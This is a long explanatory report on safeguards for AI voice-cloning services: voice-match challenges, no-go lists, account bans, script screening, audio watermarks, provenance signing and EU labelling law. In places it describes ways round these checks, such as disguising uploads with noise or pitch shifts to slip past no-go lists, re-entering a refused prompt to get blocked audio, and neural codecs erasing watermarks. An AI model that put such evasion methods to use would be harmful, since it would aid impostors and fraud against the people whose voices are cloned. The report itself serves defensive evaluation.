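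Some owners can no longer match their older recordings. Illness can make a voice hoarse or weak, and ageing changes it gradually, so an actor of 70 may not sound like recordings made at 40. Hormone treatment can change a transgender man's voice within a year. These people may have particularly good reasons for wanting to clone the older recording, or for not wanting anyone else to.

An accent is more likely to cause problems when the system checks the words than when it matches the voice. The voice match compares recordings of the same person, so a strong regional accent should appear in both and largely cancel out. The speech recogniser relies on what it learned from other people's speech. People who stammer or have slurred speech may also fail the word check, even though the voice is theirs. NHIMG, an industry site about identity security, warns that speech impairments and accents can lead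 to false rejections and that staff then override the check by hand, but it gives no figures.

A group of speakers can also be too easy to impersonate. If a network was trained on few voices like theirs, it may give many of them similar embeddings, which makes the false acceptance rate within the group higher than average. NIST therefore requires biometric systems to reach a rate of one in 10,000 for every demographic group with one fixed threshold. It names sex and skin tone as categories to consider, but for voices, accent, age and health seem at least as relevant.

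PatientDesk can't tell from its test whether its check is fair in this sense. If four of the 13 speakers had the same regional accent, they would account for about 26 of the 84 genuine pairs. Even if all 26 passed, the true failure rate for that accent could still be around 11%. The company would need to recruit dozens of people from each group and record each person on several days. Microsoft similarly advised customers using a speaker verification service that accepted scores of 0.5 and above to experiment on their own data before choosing a threshold.

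Until a service has such data, it can give people who fail the check another way to verify themselves. It could offer a second sentence to read, accept a more recent recording if the original is too old to match the person's present voice, or pass the case to a human reviewer. Human review needs care, because impostors will use whichever route is easiest, and anyone can claim to have a cold.

### What happens to the voice data

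A check like this collects sensitive information from everyone to catch a few impostors. A speaker embedding is biometric data, and a voice, unlike a password, is hard to change after a leak. The recordings are sensitive too, because Alania-2 accepts references as short as three seconds, and someone who stole a collection of challenge readings could use it to clone the voice of everyone in it.

PatientDesk asks for separate consent to the comparison. It computes the embeddings in memory without storing them, deletes the uploaded recordings seven days after training, and keeps customers' voice data in the EU. These are sensible limits, though the fine-tuned adapter still exists after the recordings are deleted.

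Deleting recordings quickly also destroys evidence. A person who discovers an unauthorised clone eight days after training may have no original audio to examine. Speechify instead keeps the reading as the voice's consent record, according to its *Voice cloning consent*. OpenAI doesn't offer voice creation under Zero Data Retention, its arrangement for customers who don't want it to keep their data. A compromise would be to delete the training recordings but keep the short reading in an encrypted archive that staff could open only in a dispute.

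A voice-cloning service has to compare the voice samples itself, and so has to receive the voice, because the person asking for a clone may be the impostor the check is meant to stop and could tamper with software on their own device. For logins, NIST instead recommends comparing biometric samples on the user's device, since a central server is a more tempting target. That advice suits a phone, whose owner wants the lock to work.

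The law may treat the comparison more strictly than the recording. ConductAtlas' *Voice and Biometric Data Collection*, a commentary on a Microsoft privacy policy, says processing voice data may trigger Article 9 of the EU's data protection regulation, which covers especially sensitive data, and Illinois's biometric privacy act. A service would need legal advice on both laws. It should also give people who don't want their voices measured another way to prove ownership, as NIST requires for logins.

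### Clones that skip the check

None of this protects people from Alania-2 instant clones, for which PatientDesk still takes the user's word. Fine-tuned clones are closer copies, but an instant clone is probably good enough for an impostor making a short phone call.

The gap also weakens other companies' checks, because PatientDesk blocks only its own pending sentences. A customer could make an instant clone with Alania-2 and have it read another service's challenge.

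Saygili and colleagues plan to add live verification to instant clones. The check should need little computing, since the service took under three seconds to reject the wrong speaker in a live test. It would mostly burden people who can't be present or no longer sound like their recordings, including many patients, so PatientDesk would need to offer them a manual alternative before making the check compulsory.

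## Refusing protected voices and policing accounts

An impostor with a good clone can pass a live challenge, and some services don't run one. A hosted service can also guard against misuse by refusing to clone certain voices, whoever asks, and by watching for misuse and closing the accounts used for it.

### How a no-go list works

A service with a no-go list stores a speaker embedding for each person it refuses to clone. When a customer uploads a reference recording, the service compares the recording's embedding with every stored one and keeps the highest similarity:

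s* = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_N)

Here N is the number of people on the list, and s₁ is the similarity to the first person. If s* is above a threshold, the service refuses to make the clone.

Getting past a no-go list is probably easier for an impostor than passing a live challenge, though the software makes the same kind of comparison in both. The challenge requires audio that closely resembles the target's voice, while audio can get past the list by scoring just a little lower than the target's voice normally would.

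ElevenLabs has the best-documented list of protected voices and has widened it over time. An older version of its help page *What are No-Go Voices?* described the list as covering political figures, including those in "presidential elections in the US and UK", although the UK has no presidential elections. According to ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024), the list covered "hundreds" of candidates, officials and celebrities by the time of that year's US election. That is fewer than the 1,255 members of the US Congress and the European Parliament combined. The current *What are No-Go Voices?* refers to "prominent public figures", and ElevenLabs' *Safety* adds "other high risk voices" without defining them.

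OpenAI called for no-go lists in March 2024, but its current guide to custom voices doesn't mention one. The company may use a list without describing it, or it may rely on its sales team to refuse customers who want to clone a senator's voice.

The best outside test of a list of protected voices is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (May 2024). Researchers used public videos of eight politicians to try to make six cloning tools produce five false statements in each voice, for a total of 40 attempts per tool. ElevenLabs blocked all 25 attempts to imitate Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer. It blocked none of the 15 attempts to imitate Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton, and 14 of those produced convincing fakes. The other five tools (Descript, Invideo AI, PlayHT, Speechify and Veed) blocked nothing,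 even though Veed had a policy against using its tool to influence elections.

The 25 blocked attempts count as only five separate tests, one for each voice, because the same recording of Biden would presumably match the list whatever the clone was going to say. Software that missed 45% of the people on the list would still catch all five about one time in 20. The test is therefore much better evidence of who was on the list than of how reliably the software recognised them. There doesn't seem to be a comparable test of the longer list ElevenLabs now uses.

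### Why long lists flag innocent people

Suppose that one comparison wrongly matches an innocent customer with a listed person with probability f. The customer escapes that match with probability 1 − f, and escapes all N of them with probability (1 − f)^N, if the comparisons are independent. The chance of at least one false match is then:

1 − (1 − f)^N

| Chance of a false match in one comparison | 100 people listed | 1,000 people listed | 10,000 people listed |
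|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% (the rate PatientDesk reports for its voice match) | 36% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 (NIST's limit for logins) | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

PatientDesk's threshold works tolerably for comparing a customer with one voice, but with a list of 1,000 people it would block almost everybody.

Real comparisons aren't independent. A woman with a high voice who doesn't sound like one deep-voiced senator probably doesn't sound like the others either. In *VoxWatch*, Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero (2023) measured the effect of a list's length using recordings of celebrity interviews. They stored 30 seconds of each listed person's speech, tested five-second samples, and set the threshold so that the software missed 5% of the samples from listed people. With the weakest of their three models, the share of unlisted people wrongly flagged rose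 from 2.4% with 50 names to 16.1% with 500, somewhat less than the formula's prediction of about 22%.

Better models make far fewer false matches. With 1,210 names on the list, one of the stronger models wrongly flagged only 3.7% of samples from unlisted people. Adjusting the scores for background noise and similar factors reduced this to 2.9%, which by the formula is about one false match in 41,000 comparisons. At that rate, a service with 100,000 honest customers would still wrongly stop about 2,900 of them.

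Face recognition has the same difficulty. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews studies in which larger collections contained stronger lookalikes. In one study, accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the collection grew tenfold.

A service also needs to test its list on new speakers who aren't on it. *MCE 2018* (Shon, Dehak and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which teams had to recognise 3,631 suspected fraudsters among callers to a call centre. Every team reported beating the organisers' system on the practice data, but only 40% of the entries did so in the final test, where the innocent callers were all new.

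### The cost of a stricter threshold

Raising the threshold wrongly flags fewer innocent customers but lets through more recordings of people on the list. When Peri and colleagues held false alarms at 0.5%, their weakest model missed 10.1% of samples from listed people when the list had 50 names and 21.1% when it had 500. The samples were ordinary, undisguised interview clips.

An impostor could disguise the recording by adding noise, playing it through a phone line, or raising its pitch slightly before uploading it and then lowering the clone's pitch. No public test shows how well this works against a no-go list. The impostor also learns from each refusal that the recording needs more disguise. ElevenLabs reported in 2024 that it monitors and acts against users who try to generate blocked voices, which should limit how long someone can experiment from one account.

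Recording conditions also affect the scores. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* that two recordings score as more alike when they come from the same or similar sessions, because the embeddings also reflect the microphone and the room. An unknown guest on a famous host's podcast might therefore score as too similar to the host, while the host's own voice on a bad phone line might not match at all.

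This can ruin an otherwise sensible adjustment to the scores, based on how similar each listed person is to everyone else on the list. Heo and colleagues tried several versions of this adjustment on recordings of meetings. With three of them, the share of speech attributed to the right person fell from 82% to between 42% and 48%, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The same three raised that share to about 85% when they used outside voices instead. In a separate test with 150 listed speakers, the researchers' own method found 87% of those speakers' segments at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, up from 82% without it.

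A service can improve this trade-off by asking for more audio. Peri and colleagues found clear gains from lengthening samples up to about 30 seconds, but little gain beyond that. ElevenLabs accepts ten seconds for an instant clone, which is convenient for customers but gives the software less to compare. Averaging the scores of two models also cut false alarms by 44% compared with the better model alone.

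### Soundalikes, satire and private people

A list of protected voices will wrongly stop some people from cloning their own voice because they naturally sound like a celebrity. A service could investigate matches instead of refusing them automatically. An identity document and a short video call would show that the customer isn't the celebrity and naturally sounds that way. At a false alarm rate of 2.9%, this would mean 290 reviews for every 10,000 honest customers, which a large service could manage if it charged for cloning.

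People on a list of protected voices sometimes want clones of their own voices. ElevenLabs prohibits mimicking elected officials, but it has also helped lawmakers "reclaim their voices". A service that keeps such a list therefore needs a way for the people on it to give permission, which it should preferably confirm through a published office number.

Impressionists are harder to handle when software checks uploads against a list of protected voices. A good impression can convince an audience through rhythm and favourite phrases, while its speaker embedding may still be closer to the impressionist's normal voice. In that case, a customer could upload an impression of a listed politician and get a usable fake without triggering a match. If the software did match it, the service would be stopping an impressionist from cloning their own performance.

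No-go lists also block satire, which the NO FAKES bill and the Danish proposal both exempt. The software rejects a listed voice before the customer has written a script, so it can't make an exception for satire. To allow it, a company would have to read scripts and judge them, perhaps during an election. A company can reasonably decline to do that, especially as satirists can still hire an impressionist.

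The larger gap is that a list of prominent figures leaves out private people, such as the school principal in Baltimore and the daughter whose voice a scammer apparently used in Martinez. Adding private people would require storing their biometric data, and false matches would increase as the list grew. With a million names and a false match rate of one in a million, the formula gives a 63% chance of stopping an innocent customer. *VoxBlink2* (2024) describes its benchmark as the first of this kind with more than ten thousand speakers, so a register of millions would go far beyond what researchers have tested.

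A service can protect some private people by category. ElevenLabs' terms, for example, forbid cloning a minor's voice, though the company can enforce this only if it notices that a voice is a child's.

### Finding out who the customer is

Account controls don't depend on whose voice the customer wants, so they can protect private people too. ElevenLabs had few at first. In early 2023, users of the message board 4chan posted clips made with its test version, including one of an Emma Watson soundalike reading from *Mein Kampf*. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* reports that the company responded by considering whether to require payment information or a full identity check.

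By the 2024 US election, ElevenLabs required everyone who used its cloning tools to give contact and payment details. It uses these to block accounts linked to fraud or to "high-risk geographies" when people sign up. Several of the companies in the Consumer Reports test asked only for a name and an email address. A payment card is better evidence of identity because a bank has usually checked who the cardholder is. But criminals can buy stolen card details, and blocking whole regions shuts out honest people who live there.

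Synthesia, which makes AI-generated videos, has a stricter rule. Fortune (2024) reports that its users have to verify their identity and give consent before they create a video. But an identity check identifies only the person who makes the content. For the Biden robocall, it would have led to the magician who made the audio, not to the consultant who ordered it.

Customers who resell access create a similar problem, since the provider knows who they are but not who their users are. During its 2024 trial, OpenAI didn't let partners build tools that let individual users create their own voices. That prevented the problem, but it also ruled out many products partners might have wanted to sell.

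Limits on the number of clones slow down some crimes more than others. A gang that makes fake distress calls needs a new clone for each family, so a cap like OpenAI's 20 cloned voices per organisation would hinder it, but a political robocall needs only one clone for thousands of calls. A service could also give new accounts a much lower cap and raise it after a few weeks of normal use, which would make accounts opened to replace banned ones less useful.

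### Screening what the clone will say

A service can check each script before generating the audio. The crudest method is a list of forbidden phrases. A classifier, a model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text, can also catch different wordings of the same request.

In the one public test of such a screen, Invideo AI refused to generate a warning about bomb threats at polling stations for only two of the eight politicians, on the grounds that it promoted fear and potential misinformation. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate got the refused audio by entering the same prompt again. Invideo AI also wrote its own script from a short prompt, producing a minute of a fake Biden urging people to stay away from the polls.

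ElevenLabs has a classifier for political content, which it introduced while its rules banned all political campaigning. It is difficult for software to separate permitted political content from prohibited content. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) promotes voice AI for telling people how to register and where to vote, but a script with the wrong polling date looks almost identical to one with the right date.

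Scam scripts are just as hard to recognise from the words alone, but other facts can help. A plea for bail money, for example, is more suspicious if it comes from a two-day-old account that has cloned 15 voices.

Screening scripts can also catch scams that don't imitate a specific person, which a no-go list can't do. A romance scammer, for example, may use one of the ready-made "flirty" voices in ElevenLabs' library. But there is no script to screen when a criminal talks through voice conversion software, so the service would have to transcribe and judge the call as it happens.

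### Logs, reports and bans

A service can trace a harmful recording to the customer who made it if it logs the account, voice, text and time of every request. ElevenLabs' chief executive said in April 2024 that the company could trace everything it generates to a specific account, according to Fortune. No outsider appears to have tested this across many recordings. The logs are also sensitive, because if someone speaks through a cloned voice, they record what that person says in private.

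Someone still has to tell the service that the recording exists. ElevenLabs has a form on which anyone can report misuse, and it also uses classifiers, human reviewers and outside organisations to detect misuse. A form works best for fakes that circulate publicly. The victim of a fake distress call rarely has a recording and does not know which company's software made the voice.

When a user breaks its rules, ElevenLabs can issue a warning, remove the voice, put the user on probation, ban the account or refer the case to the police. In an earlier version of its safety page, the company promised to ban violators permanently. It now reserves bans for "persistent or serious violators", which is fairer to someone who breaks a rule by mistake but gives impostors more chances.

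Companies usually ban accounts after the harm is done. Fortune (2024) reported that ElevenLabs banned the account behind the Biden robocall within six days, but the calls had gone out on the first day. At the time, five of the company's about 40 employees handled content. A ban may still prevent the next fraud if the customer can't return with another payment card.

### What providers have disclosed

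ElevenLabs admits that its safeguards sometimes block honest users and miss malicious ones, but its safety page doesn't state how often. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed asking for figures, and the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published the letters. She asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for scams and how it kept them from coming back. She also asked how many attempts to clone a listed voice it had detected, how many it had stopped before a clone was created, and what percentage its list caught. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) notes that such letters can show where lawmakers may act next.

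A company can't tell from its own logs how well its list of protected voices works. It can count the attempts it blocked and the clones it discovered later, but not the clones it never noticed, so its estimate of the list's success will tend to be too high. In a fairer test, testers would upload recordings of people known to be on the list, with their permission, at different lengths and qualities. They should also upload the voices of several thousand unlisted people, since a company can block every celebrity's voice by blocking nearly everyone's.

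### When the model runs elsewhere

These controls don't work on a model that someone runs on their own machine, because there is no account to suspend and the developer doesn't see the reference recording or the script. A developer could include a no-go list with the download, but users could delete the few lines of code that check voices against it.

Checks at the point of publication still work, because they examine the audio itself. In September, Macdonald (2026) reported in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* that YouTube now also uses voice matching to search for deepfakes of its creators. This could find fakes whether they were made with VoxCPM2 or ElevenLabs. YouTube has the same problem with false matches as a cloning service does, and it can't check phone calls.

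## Marking generated speech and tracing it

A hosted service that logs every request can look up who made a recording, but someone must first work out that the recording came from that service. A watermark makes this easier by placing an inaudible signal in generated audio that software can later recognise. A provenance record also helps by giving signed information about where a recording came from and how it was made.

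### How a watermark works

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced AudioSeal, which later papers often use as a point of comparison. It consists of two neural networks trained together, a generator that adds a faint signal to speech and a detector that finds it. Training distorts the audio between the two, for example with noise or MP3 compression, so that the generator learns to produce a signal that survives. It also penalises audible signals, using the fact that a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it.

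AudioSeal's detector gives a probability for every sample of the audio that it is watermarked, which makes 80,000 probabilities for a five-second clip at 16,000 samples a second. If someone pastes a watermarked cloned sentence into a real interview, the detector can show where the sentence starts and ends.

A watermark can also carry a message. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) describes a system that embeds a ten-bit message in speech. The software copies each bit three times, making 30 bits. It then converts the speech into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. A neural network blends the 30 bits into the grid, repeating them for as long as the speech lasts. The software removes the mark from the 10% of the grid where it would harm the sound most, then turns the grid back into audio. To read the message, a second network recovers the 30 bits,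 giving more weight to some moments than others. If one copy of a bit comes out wrong, the other two can correct it.

AudioSeal and CRAW both mark speech that already exists. A developer can instead make the cloning model produce marked speech directly, but this requires retraining the model and doesn't work on other recordings.

Three figures describe how useful a mark is. The detection rate is the share of marked recordings that the software recognises. The false alarm rate is the share of unmarked recordings that it wrongly reports as marked. The capacity is the length of the message in bits, and n bits allow 2ⁿ different messages. CRAW's ten bits allow 1,024 and AudioSeal's 16 bits allow 65,536. Either is enough to identify a company or a model, but a service would need 20 bits to give each of a million customers a separate number. Some systems carry no message and show only that a mark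 is present.

### How well marks survive

*A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (Özer, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested four watermarking systems on speech, music and everyday sounds, using 20 kinds of distortion. On undistorted audio, AudioSeal recovered 99.7% of the bits correctly but only 96.2% of the complete messages. Tracing requires the complete message, because one wrong bit in a customer number points to a different customer. In speech under the harsher distortions, AudioSeal recovered 91% of the bits and 72% of the complete messages.

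Neural codecs, which rebuild compressed speech with a neural network, did by far the most damage. After one such codec, none of the four systems recovered a complete message. Two of them, including AudioSeal, did no better after retraining on the distortions in the test. Özer and colleagues argue that the problem is fundamental, because a watermark hides information in the parts of the sound that people can't hear, which a codec discards to save space. If both technologies keep improving, they expect codecs to end up removing the watermarks.

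Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, gives a more hopeful result. The paper describes a new mark that carries no message, trained on speech that had passed through two very efficient neural codecs. The test used 1,000 clips, with each detector set to a false alarm rate of 1%:

| What happened to the marked speech | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
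| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| MP3 compression at a low bitrate | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Loss of sound above 4,000 hertz | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Room echo | 82% | 100% | 25% |
| Two older neural codecs | 63–100% | 1–99% | 98% |
| Four newer neural codecs | 1–2% | 0–2% | 63–84% |

At this setting, a detector that guessed at random would also find 1% of the marks, so AudioSeal and WavMark were useless after the newer codecs. The new mark did much better there but survived ordinary processing less well. Its success was partly due to its training, which used two of the four newer codecs. Listeners hardly noticed the mark. On a scale from −3 to 3, 26 people rated the marked speech 0.09 points below the original, a difference small enough to be chance.

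AudioSeal's messages never survived the codec called DAC in Özer and colleagues' test, yet Juvela detected AudioSeal's mark every time after DAC. The two tests used different versions of the codec, and they also differed in what they measured, since the first checked whether the message could be read and the second whether the mark could be detected. Software can often detect a mark even when it can no longer read the message, so a company may learn that a recording is its own without learning which customer made it.

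CRAW was also designed to survive neural codecs. Chernin and Fetaya report F1 scores, which combine missed marks and false alarms. If the test had equal numbers of marked and unmarked clips, their scores imply that CRAW's detection rate was between about 71% and 98% after three neural codecs, while none of the five older systems exceeded about 15%. They judged every system by its message bits, which probably makes AudioSeal look worse than a test for the mark's presence would. CRAW also survived software that removes background noise, while AudioSeal failed almost completely. Voice calls and video conferences routinely use codecs and noise removal, as they point out, so a mark can disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

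Other researchers are trying to place the mark in the code that a neural codec keeps instead of in the sound, as in *NeuMark* (2026) and *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026).

A false alarm rate of 1% is too high for screening calls, because few calls are likely to use cloned voices. A longer embedded message can reduce false alarms. If unmarked speech produces random bits, it will match a given 10-bit message about once in 1,024 tries, but a given 16-bit message only about once in 65,536.

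### Kyutai's reasons for not watermarking

Kyutai gives two reasons for leaving watermarks out of Kyutai TTS. First, people can easily switch off the watermark in an open-source model. Second, in the lab's early experiments, passing the audio once through Mimi, Kyutai's own neural codec, removed every watermark used by existing text-to-speech systems.

The lab was in a good position to judge, because Alexandre Défossez, who co-wrote Kyutai's explanation, had also helped develop AudioSeal. Juvela's test later supported the second reason, since AudioSeal's detection rate was 1.3% after the audio passed through Mimi. But the new mark in the same test survived Mimi 84% of the time, so Kyutai's claim about the watermarks of 2025 is no longer true of every watermark.

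If the watermark is added in a separate step after the model has generated the speech, users can skip that step. Juvela's design avoids the separate step by retraining the decoder, the part that turns codes into sound, so that everything it produces carries the mark. The codes stay the same, so a speech model that already uses them could work with the new decoder unchanged. This would make the mark harder to leave out by accident. It wouldn't stop a capable user who controls all the software, and it would achieve little if an unmarked decoder for the same codes was already public, as Mimi's is.

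A mark may help trace generated speech even if a determined user can avoid it. Many people who misuse a model will run it as they downloaded it, and may not know that it marks its output. Nothing in the record of the Biden robocall, for example, suggests that the magician tried to disguise which tool had made the audio. Nobody knows how many criminals are this careless, so nobody can say how useful a mark in an open model would be. But adding one takes the developer little work, and Kyutai could have added one as well as withholding the embedding network.

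The case for marking is much stronger for a hosted service, because the service adds the mark before the customer receives the audio. The mark is useful even if it doesn't convince the public, because a provider that receives a suspicious recording can check it for its own mark, read the message in it and search its logs. Pindrop had to infer from the sound of the Biden robocall that ElevenLabs' software had made it. A readable message could have confirmed that and, if long enough, identified the account.

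### Signing a recording in chunks

A watermark can usually hold only a little information about a recording. A provenance record can hold more, such as who issued the recording, when, and with what software. Under C2PA, the best-known standard for such records, a signed statement is attached to the file. The statement includes a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. Only the issuer has the private key needed to sign the statement, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Ono (2026) explains in *MERKLESPEECH* that ordinary re-encoding also changes the contents, so an honest copy of the recording can fail verification.

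MerkleSpeech tries to solve this by combining a signature with a watermark. The issuer cuts the recording into chunks of two seconds and computes a 256-bit fingerprint of the sound in each one. It then hashes each fingerprint together with the chunk's number and a random identifier for the recording. Next it joins the hashes in pairs:

parent = H(left, right)

Here H is the hash function. A 16-second recording has eight chunks, so eight hashes become four, then two, then one. The last hash, called the root, depends on every chunk. The issuer signs the root, publishes the signed record online, and places a watermark in each chunk with the recording's identifier, the chunk's number and a pointer to the record.

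When someone later finds a clip that contains the third chunk, the software reads the watermark, fetches the record and checks the signature. It then recomputes the chunk's fingerprint and hash. To compute the root from that hash, it needs only three more values: the hash of chunk four, the joint hash of chunks one and two, and the joint hash of chunks five to eight. If the computed root matches the signed root, the chunk is unchanged. The software repeats this for each chunk and shows which parts of the clip match.

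Ono tested the system on recordings of people reading English aloud, 200 of which carried the mark. On clean audio, 694 of 695 chunks passed both the signature check and the fingerprint check. None of 1.5 million two-second samples of unmarked speech passed both checks, but many of those samples overlapped because they came from only about five hours of recordings.

After audio was filtered to the frequency range of a traditional telephone line, 86% of 90 chunks still had a readable watermark and a valid signature, but none passed the fingerprint check. The watermark was still readable in 61% of chunks after moderate noise was added, and in none after room echo. Ono regards the failed fingerprints as useful because they show that a chunk from a known issuer has changed. But a failed fingerprint doesn't show whether the change came from a phone line or from someone doctoring a word.

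Ono didn't test the watermark against neural codecs, which is a serious gap given the other results. The mark may also be audible. Each two-second chunk carries 256 bits, about 24 times AudioSeal's rate, and at the standard setting the mark has about a thirtieth of the speech's power. Ono reports no listening test. At a quieter setting, which Ono calls nearly imperceptible, the mark didn't survive moderate noise in any chunk. Reading this version of the watermark requires a secret key, so outsiders depend on the issuer for a decoder.

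Even a perfect signature check would show only that a particular issuer signed the recording. A cloning service could validly sign speech made without the speaker's consent. Signed records are most useful to people who want to prove that a recording is theirs, such as a politician's press office.

### Who is speaking through the clone

*Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (Gerstner, 2026) addresses authorisation more directly. Someone might speak through a clone of their own voice in a video meeting, perhaps to save bandwidth or clean up the sound. The other people in the meeting would already know that the voice is synthetic, but they would want to know whether its owner is the one talking.

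The method applies to voice conversion. Gerstner, who works at the US National Security Agency, expects the converted speech to keep some habits of the person talking, such as their rhythm. A network might learn to recognise those habits whatever the voice sounds like.

To test this, Gerstner converted recorded video-call speech from 46 people into a synthetic version of each speaker's own voice and of everyone else's. This produced almost five hours of people speaking through their own voice clones and about 90 hours through other people's.

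TitaNet, an ordinary speaker verification network, was good at telling real speech from synthetic speech when it had genuine recordings of the speaker for comparison, with an AUROC of 0.98 on this collection and 0.91 on internet deepfakes of celebrities and politicians. But when its only examples were of an owner using their own clone, it also accepted other people using that clone, because it was still recognising the sound of the voice.

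Gerstner then retrained the network on 40 of the people, grouping recordings by speaker, and tested it on the other six. The results improved, but Gerstner calls them preliminary and shows them only as curves, without a summary number. Six people are too few to estimate how often the method would mistake an owner for an impostor. Gerstner also acknowledges that people talk differently when they are upset or in a noisy place.

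MerkleSpeech needs the issuer's cooperation when the recording is made. Audio avatar fingerprinting doesn't, but it needs earlier examples of the owner's speech and can't identify which company made the clone. It is also of little use against text-to-speech, because a criminal who types the words contributes no speaking habits to recognise. Finally, it treats cloned speech as authorised only if the owner is the one speaking. An actor who has licensed their voice to a studio may have authorised other people to use it, and the method would flag them all.

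### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has placed separate duties on the companies that provide generative systems and on the people and organisations that use them, called deployers. According to the European Commission, providers must mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which include audio that resembles an existing person and would falsely appear authentic. The definition doesn't mention consent, so an advertiser with a licence for an actor's voice may still have to disclose the clone.

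The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a late amendment published on 24 July, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August. Models from earlier in the year, such as Voxtral TTS and VoxCPM2, would have qualified for the extra time, which has now run out. The amendment didn't postpone deployers' duty to disclose deepfakes.

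FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine for breaking Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also notes that content published before August needs no label.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code to help companies comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Companies that sign can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply, while others must show that their own methods are adequate. The law firm Slaughter and May says the code generally requires several layers of marking, including signed metadata and an inaudible watermark, because no single technique is currently enough. Another firm, PLMJ, says companies may also keep fingerprints or logs of what they generate, but can't rely on these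 alone.

The layers make sense because they fail in different ways. Metadata can hold a detailed record but disappears when someone plays the audio and re-records it. A watermark can survive re-recording but holds very little information. The words "technically feasible" leave room for dispute about open models. Kyutai could argue that no mark in a downloadable model is robust, and a regulator could answer that some newer marks survive the codec Kyutai tested. The Commission adopted more detailed guidelines on 20 July, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

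### Missing marks and telephone calls

If software finds no mark in a recording, the recording may be real. It may also come from a model that adds no mark or from a company whose marks the software can't read, or processing may have destroyed the mark. The recording may also have been generated before 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the law doesn't require providers to go back and mark anything generated before that date.

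A missing mark is weak evidence that a recording is real if most clones have no detectable mark. Suppose that 10% of the recordings sent to a newspaper are clones, and that the newspaper can detect a mark in 30% of those clones. Out of 1,000 recordings, 100 are clones, and 30 of those have a detectable mark. If the software raises no false alarms, the other 970 recordings show no mark, and 70 of them are clones. A missing mark therefore lowers the chance that a recording is a clone only from 10% to about 7%.

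Finding a mark is much stronger evidence, but it can also mislead, because systems such as AudioSeal can mark any recording, including a real one. A politician's supporters could add a mark to a genuine but embarrassing recording and then call it a fake. A provider can guard against this by checking its logs for a matching request.

Labels work best when people see them next to the audio, for example on a social media post. The European Commission has designed a set of icons for this, but someone listening to a phone call wouldn't see them. Metadata doesn't help either, because a call transmits the sound but not the other information in the file. A watermark might survive the call, but the listener can't hear it, and their phone would need software to detect it.

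A spoken notice does reach the listener. OpenAI tells customers who create voices from written descriptions to inform listeners that the speech is AI-generated, and to preserve any watermarks and metadata. An honest company can give this notice at the start of a call, but a scammer posing as someone's daughter won't. Someone already committing fraud is unlikely to worry about a fine for breaking a labelling law. A watermark is most likely to help the victim if the scammer leaves a voicemail, because the victim can send the recording to the company whose software may have made it.
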